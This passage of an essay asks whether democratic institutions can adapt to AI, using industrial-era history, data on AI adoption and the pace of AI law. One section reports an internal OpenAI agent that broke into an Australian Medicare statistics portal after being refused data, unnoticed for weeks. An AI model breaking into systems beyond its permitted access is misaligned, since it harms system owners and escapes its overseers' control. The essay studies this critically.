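| Time to learn | Helpful | American radio, settled in seven years |
| Officials able to enforce rules | Necessary for restraining companies | The Trade Disputes Act of 1906 worked without inspectors |
| Division among elites | Helpful but risky | Germany's conservatives split in 1930, and many moved towards the Nazis |
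| A crisis | Incidental to who gains, though it speeds things up | The Depression helped bring Hitler to power |
| Trial of different rules in different places | Helpful | Southern states copied one another's ways of stopping Black people from voting |
| Ability to reverse mistakes | Helpful for technical rules | France took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850 |

Adaptation has succeeded most reliably where people had leverage. Paul Tucker, a former Bank of England official, traces this pattern back to ancient Greece in Engelsberg Ideas' *The fragile equilibrium of technology, liberty and power*. Aristotle observed that more men counted in politics when cities came to rely on heavy infantry as well as cavalry. But rulers can need people and still give them nothing, as they did with enslaved cotton pickers and Germany's forced labourers, because people have leverage only if they can refuse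 to work and survive the refusal.

Enforcement mattered most where a rule cost a company money. British factory laws achieved little before Parliament created paid inspectors. A law that only protects people from courts or censors needs much less enforcement. Even capable officials can end up serving the companies they regulate, as happened in the later years of the Interstate Commerce Commission.

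Having time to adapt helped when people used it. Parliament passed five main laws on mill work between 1802 and 1847, and several of them fixed faults in earlier ones. The handloom weavers had just as much time but did not get a minimum wage.

Neither quarrels among the rich nor a crisis reliably explains why adaptation succeeded. Such quarrels helped British mill workers in 1847, but in Germany quarrels among conservatives helped the Nazis, who had their own private army. Britain passed its union laws of the 1870s and its insurance law of 1911 without a crisis on the scale of the Depression.

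Governments learned a good deal from one another's experiments. Wisconsin repealed most of its harsh railroad law after two years, and British officials looked at American radio in 1922 and chose a different system. But governments can use the same power that lets them reverse a bad freight rate to take away a right. Roosevelt deliberately made old-age pensions hard to repeal. It may be wise to keep technical rules easy to change while protecting the rights people need to demand changes.

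Germany in 1919 met most of these conditions, which is a serious problem for any checklist. A general strike defeated a coup there in 1920. In January 1933, amid mass unemployment, the main unions did not call a strike against Hitler, and few workers answered the Communists' call for one. Workers' loss of leverage could plausibly explain the difference, but so could the lack of a conservative party that could accept losing an election.

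### Does society protect itself?

In *The Great Transformation* (1944), the Hungarian economic historian Karl Polanyi offered a theory that seems to support the optimists. An R Street Institute essay summarises this "double movement" as an expansion of markets followed by a response that seeks to restore stability. Nineteenth-century governments tried to treat labour, land and money like ordinary goods. People of all classes then sought protection from the results through factory laws, unions, tariffs and central banks. Polanyi thought this response was largely spontaneous.

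That is close to the general capacity for self-correction that some optimists rely on. But Polanyi also explained fascism as a response to the breakdown of the market system. His theory gives a reason to expect a reaction to AI, but not to expect that ordinary people will control it.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson put more weight on organisation. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), they argue that workers share in the gains from a technology only if it raises the demand for their work and they have enough power to claim a share.

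The first requirement can fail even when productivity rises sharply, because the demand for labour depends on what one more worker would add, not on average output per worker. Suppose ten weavers each make 10 yards of cloth a day. Their employer then installs power looms that make 200 yards a day with two people running them. Output per worker rises from 10 yards to 100, but a third operator would add almost nothing, so the employer has no reason to hire one.

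Something similar happened in the cotton industry, where average pay for weavers and factory workers together fell from 200 pence a week in 1806 to 108 in 1820, while productivity kept rising. Earlier spinning machines had a better effect because cheap yarn created work for weavers. After riots in 1779, workers stopped trying to block spinning machines, and economists concluded that displaced workers would always find other work. David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind.

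Acemoglu and Johnson are probably too optimistic about what happened to hand spinners. Handloom weaving employed about 240,000 people at its peak, so it could not have absorbed all of the roughly 700,000 people employed in hand spinning in 1770.

The evidence for the second requirement is also weaker than it looks. Acemoglu and Johnson report wide agreement that real wages grew steadily from the mid or late 1830s. Many working men in towns did not get the vote until 1867, and unions were not secure until the 1870s. Wages therefore rose for a generation before workers had much formal power. Organised power seems to have mattered more for hours, safety and political influence than for the first rise in wages.

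Organised people can sometimes succeed even when they have nothing to withhold. Acemoglu and Johnson, in *The Antidemocratic Turn of Technology, and How We Turn It Back*, give the example of AIDS activists, who had few political allies in the late 1980s. They changed public opinion and won millions of dollars for research, and by the late 1990s new drugs could slow the disease. But drug companies stood to profit from what these activists wanted, whereas a campaign to stop employers from replacing staff would ask powerful companies to give something up.

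### Who could have stopped the machines?

In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the Oxford economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues that governments before the Industrial Revolution often blocked labour-saving machines because they feared unrest, and that Britain industrialised first partly because its rulers came to side with manufacturers. In 1812, the government sent soldiers against the Luddites.

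On Frey's account, the long-run gains in living standards from industrialisation depended on workers losing early and becoming stronger later. If the Luddites had been strong enough to win, they might have kept their wages but delayed the growth that later made British workers richer. This complicates the view that worker power made industrialisation a success. Few Luddites would have agreed to lose for the sake of later growth, since most of the gains came when they were old or dead.

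Frey's theory also suggests a kind of adaptation that optimists seldom mention. Unlike most Luddites, workers who fear AI can vote, so they might persuade governments to block some uses of it. That would preserve some of the public's power but reduce the prosperity that many optimists promise.

### Do good times need a crash?

Carlota Perez, a scholar of innovation, thinks lasting reform follows a regular cycle. Her *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024) dates the starts of five technological revolutions to the 1770s, 1830s, 1870s, 1910s and 1970s. In the early decades of each, investors pour money into new industries, inequality grows and a bubble forms. After the bubble bursts, there is a troubled period she calls the turning point, which has lasted between two and 17 years, according to strategy+business' *Are We on the Verge of a New Golden Age*. If governments rebuild their institutions,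 about thirty years of widely shared growth follow.

Lebdioui (2025), in *A Conversation with Carlota Perez*, reports what she thinks that rebuilding involved:

- Governments chose a direction for the new technology, and had enough revenue and good enough civil servants to pursue it.
- They restrained monopolies, steered finance back towards production and won enough agreement among national elites.
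- They reduced inequality through welfare, education, health care and infrastructure.

American finance fits this account well, since the crash of 1929 led to the rules of 1933 and 1934. But Congress regulated radio during a boom, which the account doesn't explain. Perez's emphasis on agreement among elites also seems to conflict with the British record, in which quarrels among elites gave workers a chance to win reforms. Both could be right if reforms pass more easily when elites are divided but last longer once they agree.

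Crashes are common, but they don't reliably lead to reform. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) reports that three quarters of some 200 booms that required physical construction ended in a bust, with share prices typically falling 58% within three years of their peak. British bicycle makers went through such a bust in the 1890s, and no new age of social reform followed.

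The cycle's dates are also flexible, and the theory is hard to disprove because it sets no deadline for its golden age. As Stratechery points out, Perez's 2002 book treated the dot-com bubble as the current turning point, but by 2019 she was comparing the present to the 1930s. If the turning point began with the crash of 2000, it has already lasted 26 years, far beyond the old maximum. Perez accepts that it has broken the record.

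Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, similarly argues that historical comparisons in general are usually comforting and therefore misleading. The phrase "turning point" has this effect because it assumes that things will turn. Perez herself does not think a good outcome is guaranteed. She describes Hitler and Roosevelt as two responses to the same kind of resentment.

### Does equality need a catastrophe?

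The historian Walter Scheidel takes a much gloomier view in *The Great Leveler* (2017), arguing that large falls in inequality have nearly always come from mass warfare, revolution, state collapse or plague. In Japan, the richest 1% received about a fifth of all income in 1938 and only about 6% in 1945. Perez credits the prosperity after the Second World War largely to good policy, but in Scheidel's view the war had already done much to reduce inequality.

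His best-known example of a plague, the Black Death, killed 30% to 50% of England's people, according to the R Street Institute. A law of 1351 tried to freeze wages and imprison workers who changed jobs, but enforcement failed. Pay rose and serfdom broke down because the shortage of labour gave survivors bargaining power. Labour was also scarce in much of eastern Europe, but landlords there later tied peasants more tightly to the land. Whether workers gained from scarcity depended on who controlled the courts and soldiers.

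Britain is a possible exception to Scheidel's rule. Acemoglu and Robinson cite estimates that inequality there fell steeply between 1871 and 1901, before any mass war. Even if the data are poor, a fall that large would be hard to dismiss.

Boix replies that twentieth-century equality owed more to the technology of production, because assembly lines and electric machinery raised the pay of ordinary workers. This explains better than war does why incomes stayed fairly equal for decades after 1945, though war better explains why the largest fortunes shrank so suddenly. If Scheidel is right about war, optimists about AI are relying on a precedent in which tens of millions of people died. On Boix's account, the precedent may not apply to AI, because equality depended on machines that needed people.

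Neither account is directly about popular power. Revolution made Soviet incomes more equal while leaving workers with almost no say.

### What these scholars say about AI

Acemoglu and Johnson want to change the technology as well as the rules around it. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) argues that companies invest too little in AI that makes workers' skills more valuable, partly because of poor incentives and a belief in automation for its own sake. It considers nine remedies, including tax reform, antitrust enforcement and legal protection for workers' expertise. *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (Stone Center, 2026) adds that even with better technology, workers will need political and bargaining power to get their share.

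Acemoglu himself doubts that democracy could adapt to mass unemployment. In *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, he told Lichtenberg (2026) that he does not think liberal democracy could continue if 50% to 70% of people became jobless and felt dispensable. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute gives the optimists' answer in a Fortune article by Angelo (2026). He says people no longer do the jobs of a century ago, and "We found better jobs." He is right about the jobs, but this does not address Acemoglu's worry about democracy.

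Perez regards AI as the latest stage of the information revolution, comparable to plastics in the age of mass production. On that view, governments should already know how to manage it and are decades late. She expects trouble first, saying in The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025) that she has "not seen a golden age happening without a crash."

Frey worries more about concentration. In *Carl Benedikt Frey on AI and Growth* (2025), he says that as the industries using AI become more concentrated, companies will use it more for automation and less for new products. In the World Economic Forum's *An Oxford professor on AI's potential for humanity* (2026), he calls for new research ideas and more decentralisation. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *How Progress Ends* (2025), his book offers a historical reason: decentralised societies are better at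 exploring new technologies, while bureaucracies are better at spreading them.

Perez wants governments to choose a direction, while Frey wants many people to keep searching for one. History gives both some support. Britain's factory inspectors succeeded because a central government paid and backed them. But in American radio, a single commission favoured commercial networks within a few years of the first broadcasts, and colleges and unions never recovered the airtime they lost.

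## Is AI spreading too fast for institutions to follow?

Lasting rules for radio took about seven years, less time than for print, factories, railroads or finance. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first AI chatbot with a mass audience, in November 2022. Legislatures, courts and unions have decades to respond if AI changes society at the pace electricity did. If it moves ten times as fast as earlier technologies did, these institutions would have under six years to deal with a change as big as the railroads.

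### The case for decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, and distinguishes the invention of a technology from its diffusion, or spread into use. In slides with the same title for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives examples of the stages. Large language models were an invention, a code editor that uses one is a product, and individuals who make simple apps with that editor are early adopters. Adaptation comes last, when people and organisations change what they do to take full advantage of the technology. Laboratories can greatly speed up invention without much effect on adaptation.

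Safety concerns slow the spread of AI most where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool that American hospitals bought to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases when researchers checked it in a hospital.

An AI system can also be right most of the time and still be too unreliable to run unsupervised. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, processes 95 of every 100 invoices correctly. If nobody can tell which five are wrong, someone has to check all 100. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues argue in a paper described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026) that developers should measure reliability separately because it has lagged behind accuracy.

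Firms also have to reorganise, which can take decades. Thomas Edison opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882, but American factories gained little productivity from electricity until the 1920s. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners simply replaced the engine with a big electric motor. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the factory around the flow of work and retrained their staff.

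People learn by using a technology. Self-driving cars needed years on the roads of a few cities, where they ran into rare problems that engineers then fixed.

The speed of adoption matters for gradual disempowerment, because people lose influence only as firms and governments actually replace them. But slow adoption doesn't protect against someone who uses AI to attack a power grid. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted in May 2026, in a newsletter also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker can skip the slow work of reorganising a company.

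### Wide use, shallow use

Americans started using generative AI, which produces text, images or code, much faster than they did personal computers. VentureBeat reports an early estimate that 39.4% of working-age adults used it within two years of ChatGPT's release, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. The estimate for the summer of 2024 is now 44.6%. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, gives the latest figure as 61.8%, for the second quarter of 2026. Use grew by about 2.5 percentage points a quarter over those two years, with no clear acceleration, while the models improved very quickly.

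Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the comparison with computers makes AI's spread look more impressive than it was. A personal computer cost well over a thousand dollars in the early 1980s, while anyone can try a chatbot for free and never open it again. But in February 2026 a third of American adults under 50 told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they used chatbots every day.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2026) reports that the share of people using AI at work rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026. It also draws on a survey of nearly 14,000 workers about which of their most important tasks they did with AI's help. The table shows how many occupations and tasks passed each level of use.

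| | More than 20% of workers use AI | More than 50% | More than 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of occupations | Over 80% | 40% | 16% |
| Share of tasks | Over 40% | Under 3% | None |

Most occupations therefore have some AI users, but there is hardly any task that most workers do with AI. Predictions based on what AI can do suggested that 61% of medical secretaries would use it, but only 16.8% did. Privacy rules and the cost of errors probably explain much of the gap. Workers who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about learning, but it also suggests that workers will use AI for more tasks as they gain experience.

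The labour market looked fairly normal in the spring of 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who noted that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and pay were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. This is good evidence that AI had not yet displaced workers on a large scale, but much weaker evidence about the next ten years, because a fast technology that had only just reached most workplaces would produce much the same figures as a slow one.

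Firms had to rebuild their factories to get the most out of electric motors, but they might not have to rebuild anything to use an AI agent that takes instructions like a new employee. That possibility weakens the argument that AI will take decades to spread. In May, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues objected that Google's instructions were thousands of lines long, and that nobody could check how much the agents had copied because Google hadn't released the code. But they accepted that the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

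### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could soon produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

They start with how fast research is growing. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The work AI can do grows about 25-fold a year, they estimate, because AI companies get about 10 times as much work from the same chips and have about 2.5 times as many chips to run their models on. Suppose AI now does 1% as much research as people do. A year later it does 25% as much, and total research has grown by just over a quarter. The year after that, AI does about six times as much research as people, and the total grows more than fivefold in that year alone.

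The tenfold figure is based on prices. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in late 2022. Less than three years later, a faster and better model cost about $0.04, a 500-fold fall.

More research doesn't bring proportionally more technology, though. Discoveries tend to get harder as the easy ones run out, and some experiments can't be rushed. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect mathematics and computer science to speed up much more than drug development. A new drug must also pass trials and reach patients, so the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe apply to AI's inventions as well as to AI itself. Both views could be right if research speeds up tenfold while most workplaces change slowly.

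MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the danger by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into one decade. The first atomic bomb test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks."

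Technology can speed up without people thinking or organising any faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century in which inventions arrive at the usual rate while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If technology, thought and organisation all became ten times faster, history would simply play out sooner.

The same arithmetic works for regulation. The first American railroads opened in 1830 and Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887, 57 years later. If technology changes k times as fast as before and institutions respond s times as fast, a response that once took T years now takes T/s years. During that time society goes through

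T × k / s

years' worth of change at the old pace. The table takes k as 10.

| Speed of institutions | Years to respond | Change in the meantime, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 57 | 570 |
| Twice as fast | 28.5 | 285 |
| Ten times as fast | 5.7 | 57 |

If k were 10, a president's four-year term would contain as much technological change as the forty years from 1985 to 2025. Even doubling the speed of government, an extraordinary reform, would leave it far behind. Nobody knows whether k will get close to 10 for society as a whole, and survey data on AI at work show little sign of it so far.

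### How fast lawmakers have moved

| Law | Proposed | Adopted | In effect | Years from proposal to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned uses | April 2021 | June 2024 | February 2025 | 3.8 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | 4.3 |
| EU AI Act, most high-risk uses | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 | 6.6 |
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 1.0 |
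| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 1.8 |

The European effective dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and the American ones from Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

These laws came quickly compared with those on railroads or factories. The EU's AI Act banned practices such as social scoring, in which authorities rate people by their behaviour, little more than two years after ChatGPT's release. But the European Commission had drafted the Act before ChatGPT existed, and its draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations.

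The rules on high-risk uses matter most in ordinary people's dealings with employers and officials. They cover AI that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, as the European Commission's *AI Act* explains. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed most of them by 16 months. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason was that the technical standards companies needed to show they complied weren't ready.

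The EU took only about eight months to propose, negotiate and publish this amendment, known as the AI Omnibus, so it postponed its rules much faster than it prepared for them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists other missed deadlines. Member states had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would supervise AI, but nearly a year later only a few, including Ireland and Italy, had completed the process. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of companies, complains that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time".

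The Omnibus also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, just over six months after an official review pointed out the gap. Legislators can evidently act fast when a harm is easy to see and hardly anyone will defend it.

American states have passed narrower laws that mostly require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, without specifying how they must build their models. A similar Illinois law takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports this approach for a technology that "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track".

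Laws that require only disclosure are quick to pass, but they may not restrain companies much. New York's law applies to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue, and $3 million for later ones. The state has also been slow to set up enforcement. Its AI oversight office got its first full-time employee only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), whereas Britain began with four factory inspectors in 1833. New York's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

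US President Trump acted on AI without waiting for Congress. In June 2026 he signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily submit powerful models for government cybersecurity tests before release, as the Australian member of parliament Kate Chaney (2026) noted. The United States also uses export controls, which restrict sales of sensitive goods abroad, to limit other countries' access to AI chips.

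Shortly before the order, Kapoor and Narayanan had warned against "extraordinary" government intervention. They use the term for action that restricts something before it has done harm, burdens companies rather than the people who misuse their products, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They considered voluntary testing, then only a rumour, fairly mild by these criteria. They also called the chip controls modest, though not very effective at keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. But even a mild executive order takes effect without a vote in Congress. Presidents and ministers can keep up with AI better than legislatures can. If regulation comes to depend on them, the state may adapt in time while voters lose influence over its decisions.

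### Ninety-two days to reach the prime minister

A government can't respond to an incident until it learns that one has happened. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the safeguards of the company's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a web portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of official emails and messages to reconstruct what happened next.

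| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
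| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security office learn of the breach | 92 |

The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or deleted anything. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), writing that it "should have handled our response better".

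A rule like New York's, which requires a report within 72 hours, could have cut most of the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, if the breach was serious enough for the rule to apply. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that. OpenAI found the incident only when it reviewed billions of training and test runs, so for much of the summer the company apparently didn't know what its agent had done. An AI agent can break into a government system without anyone noticing, whereas a railroad accident left wreckage and witnesses, and a radio station that broke the rules drowned out its neighbours.

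Australia's government reacted quickly once it knew. It set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and it now plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

### Can institutions use AI to catch up?

Officials, like companies, can use AI. Software can search billions of agent runs, far more than any human team could read. AI could also draft technical standards, compare companies' safety reports and sort public comments. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start building such tools now, along with tools for negotiation and advice, and to remove rules that needlessly stop officials from using advanced AI.

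How much this helps depends on how much of the work AI can't speed up. If r is the share of a response's time that resists, and AI makes the rest s times faster, the whole response becomes

1 / (r + (1 − r) / s)

times faster. Suppose 30% of the time resists and AI does everything else 100 times faster. The whole response is then only about 3.3 times faster, and a still better AI would hardly improve on that. To respond ten times faster, a government would need to have less than a tenth of the process resist.

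Elections are hard to speed up because constitutions fix their dates. A country could hold them more often, but voters need to live with a policy before they can judge it, and a new party needs time to find members and candidates. An AI system could advise voters in seconds, but that would not shorten either process much.

AI could save courts a great deal of time on research and drafting. But a court can rule only after someone brings a case and both sides have had a chance to answer, and the loser can usually appeal. The Supreme Court upheld the Wagner Act 21 months after Congress passed it. Even with perfect AI assistance, the Court would have had to wait for a company to break the law and fight the order against it.

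Trust will probably be the slowest to develop. Most depositors at federally insured savings institutions stayed calm during the runs of 1985, but by then federal insurance had been paying out for half a century. People asked to accept an AI system's decision about their pension or their prison sentence will reasonably want to see a track record of its decisions, which will take years to build.

Some delays also exist to protect people. Public notice, comment periods and repeated votes in parliament give those affected a chance to find out and object. A government that let AI write and approve rules overnight could keep pace with AI, but farmers, unions and small firms could not keep up with the new rules. AI companies would find it easier, since they usually have the best systems before any regulator does.

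Both sides of this debate favor preparing now. MacAskill and Moorhouse want agreements on sharing power to be reached before AI takes off, because there may be no time to negotiate them afterwards. Kapoor and Narayanan expect more time but doubt that governments will use it well. They want heavy investment in society's ability to withstand misuse of AI, and warn that policymakers who delay will end up with emergency measures that cost more and work less well.

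## Does AI remove the bargaining power that past reforms rested on?

Having more time to adapt helps only people who still have something to bargain with. British mill workers could stop a mill, and Soviet soldiers could refuse to storm a parliament. If AI systems do the work, guard the parliament and generate the profits that the state taxes, ordinary people may have nothing left to withhold, even if the change comes slowly.

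Kulveit and colleagues use the calculator to illustrate how AI differs from earlier machines. The calculator did the arithmetic, but people still had to decide which sums to do and what the answers meant. AI can increasingly do those things too. Past machines ruined many workers, including Britain's hand spinners, but employers and governments still needed large numbers of people for something else.

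### What governments need people for

Kulveit and colleagues describe several ways in which states depend on their citizens.

| What the state needs | How this limits rulers today | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | A government that neglects its people's skills loses revenue | Most revenue comes from AI companies' profits |
| Police and soldiers | They can refuse orders or let a crowd overthrow the government | Machines watch people, predict protests and fight |
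| Officials | They can delay or soften a harmful policy | Software carries out policy as its owners intend |
| Judges and lawyers | They interpret the law with human judgement | AI systems draft and interpret laws that people can't follow without help |

The discretion of officials and courts is easy to overlook. In the eighteenth century, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from an English house carried the death penalty, so juries often valued the goods at 39. After 1834, many Poor Law officials kept helping people at home instead of sending them to the workhouse. But officials in the American South used the same discretion to turn away Black voters, whom software might have treated more fairly. Kulveit and colleagues accept that automated government could reduce crime and petty corruption and improve services, but they worry that citizens could no longer influence it.

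The security forces matter most in a crisis. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that AI systems loyal to a dictator could replace the human supporters who now run the state and prevent uprisings. Replacing most of them might be enough, because the ruler could then buy the loyalty of the rest. Giving half a million soldiers $10 million each would cost $5 trillion, which no ruler could afford, but giving 500 technicians $10 million each would cost $5 billion.

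*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make dictators less secure, because nobody can frighten an AI agent into confessing or obeying, and because automation would leave more citizens redundant and angry. That may be right, but an AI system that ignores a dictator won't necessarily respond to voters either.

### Which workers industry needed

Boix argues that democracy depends partly on which workers industry needs. He applies this argument to three periods, which he names after the places that typified them.

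Manchester's early cotton mills replaced craftsmen with unskilled workers. The same change came later to American manufacturing, where the skilled share of the workforce fell from 39% in 1850 to 23% in 1910. Wages were low, and the rich blocked full democracy.

In Detroit, the home of the car assembly line, employers needed semi-skilled workers and paid them more. The average yearly wage in the American car industry rose from $594 in 1904 to over $1,600 in 1924, although prices also nearly doubled. By the middle of the twentieth century, democracy was secure in the rich countries.

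Silicon Valley's computers then took over much routine factory and office work. Almost 45% of working-age Americans had routine jobs in the mid-1980s, compared with 31% in 2014. American workers' productivity doubled between 1975 and 2016, while the median worker's earnings stayed flat. In the late 1950s almost 80% of Americans thought politicians cared about their opinions, and now only about 20% do.

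Boix's account explains why democracy became secure after 1945 better than how it began. France gave all men the vote in 1848, and Britain gave it to many working men in 1867 and 1884, when factories still relied heavily on unskilled labour. Computers can't explain all of the later distrust either. In the GovAI talk *Carles Boix and Sir Tim Besley on Democratic Capitalism at the Crossroads*, Boix notes that trust was already falling in the United States during the Vietnam War and that it rose in Finland.

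For AI, Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, considers two scenarios.

| | Quasi-automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Workers that firms still need | Only the highly skilled | None |
| Who gains | Owners and highly skilled workers | Owners |
| Who loses | All other workers | All workers |
| Average income in rich countries | Rises | Rises |
| Inequality | High | Extremely high if AI is expensive to build |

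Boix thought quasi-automation more likely, relying on a 2017 forecast by Frey and Michael Osborne that low-paid jobs were most at risk. That forecast came before large language models, which are much better at office work than at manual work such as plumbing. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect companies to stop hiring junior office staff first, then to replace their managers, and later to replace manual workers with robots. If they are right, electricians may keep their bargaining power longer than analysts.

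### Do rich countries have more to lose?

Boix doubts that AI will destroy democracy in rich countries, because prosperity has protected it so far. He counts 69 democracies that broke down between 1800 and 2007. Half had incomes below $2,500 per person, another third between $2,500 and $5,000, and none above $10,000, all adjusted for inflation. In the GovAI talk he puts the risk of breakdown at about 6% a year for poor democracies and close to zero for very rich ones. At 6% a year, a democracy has a 29% chance of lasting twenty years.

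One explanation is that extra money matters less to people who already have plenty. At some point, fighting to block democracy costs the rich more than paying the taxes that voters choose. The strength of this effect depends on how quickly the value of money falls. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income y, a 20% tax hurts equally at every income, because

ln(0.8y) − ln(y) = ln(0.8)

whatever y is. The economist Richard Layard and two colleagues, whom Boix cites, estimate that the value of money falls slightly faster than this. Their figure implies that the same tax hurts a little over half as much at ten times the income. Boix, in *Democratic capitalism at the crossroads*, writes that incomes are now ten to fifteen times higher than when industrialisation began, so the effect could be substantial.

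The record of rich democracies is impressive, but all of them needed their workers. Boix prefers another explanation, that modern industry made incomes more equal and so reduced conflict. AI could undo that equality. He replies that in recent research on all independent countries since 1900, high incomes cancelled the harm that inequality does to democratic stability. Hungary may now be an exception to his rule. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group, classed it as an "electoral autocracy" from 2018, although its income per person was well above $10,000.

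Boix also expects elections to correct some of the damage. Politicians who fear losing office have a reason to retrain workers, redistribute income or even block some uses of AI. He calls this "re-equilibration", which resembles the capacity for self-correction that other optimists describe. It works only if politicians answer to voters rather than donors. The richest 0.01% of American households gave 10–15% of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s but 40% in 2012. They gave about as much as trade unions in the 1980s and four times as much as unions by 2012.

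Employers may also have less reason to support public spending. In the twentieth century they benefited from schools and health care because they needed capable workers. An AI company with a small staff would gain little from either.

### Is democracy a passing phase?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, is more pessimistic, and asked in a 2021 essay whether democracy was a fad. He first noted that states have existed for about five thousand years, and that nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two centuries. Other trends have lasted as long as modern democracy and then reversed. Athens and some other Greek cities were partly democratic for a couple of hundred years. Witch-hunting spread across Europe in the sixteenth century and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth.

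These examples show that a two-century trend can end, but Garfinkel doesn't count how often they do. He acknowledges that Christianity and Islam have kept spreading for much longer.

Garfinkel's economic argument is stronger. Industrialisation made elites more afraid of strikes and riots. It also made them less afraid of voters, because a factory is harder to divide up than an estate. Automation could reverse both changes. Strikes would achieve nothing, and machines could suppress protests. Most people might live on welfare payments and vote for much larger ones, since nobody could claim that the owners had earned their wealth by working harder. He therefore thinks we may be living in a period between industrialisation and automation when conditions happen to suit democracy. He is writing about the next several centuries, so his argument is weak evidence about the next few decades.

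Drago and Laine expect trouble much sooner. Their "intelligence curse" takes its name from the resource curse, the tendency of some countries with valuable minerals to remain poor and badly governed. A government that earns its money from oil gets little return from educating its people, and Drago and Laine think governments and companies that earn theirs from AI will be in the same position. They expect AI to be worse than oil because oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and because oil can't replace soldiers and officials. A country that taxed AI heavily to support its people might also fall behind its rivals.

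Drago and Laine don't think this outcome is inevitable. They want companies to build AI that makes people more useful, and want governments to strengthen democratic institutions before the incentives change.

### When revolution stops being a threat

Acemoglu and Robinson's model of the franchise can show what happens when people become less able to threaten the elite. In the earlier example, with 1 unit of capital for each poor person and 16 for each rich one, putting up with the elite is worth 10 to a poor person. Revolution is worth

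50 × m

where m is the share of the capital that survives the fighting. The example set m at 0.3.

Suppose AI reduces m to 0.15, perhaps because automated weapons do more damage or because owners can disable their data centres from abroad.

| Share of capital that survives | Value of revolution | Value of doing nothing | What the elite does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 15 | 10 | Offers money or the vote |
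| 0.20 | 10 | 10 | Has almost no reason to offer anything |
| 0.15 | 7.5 | 10 | Concedes nothing |

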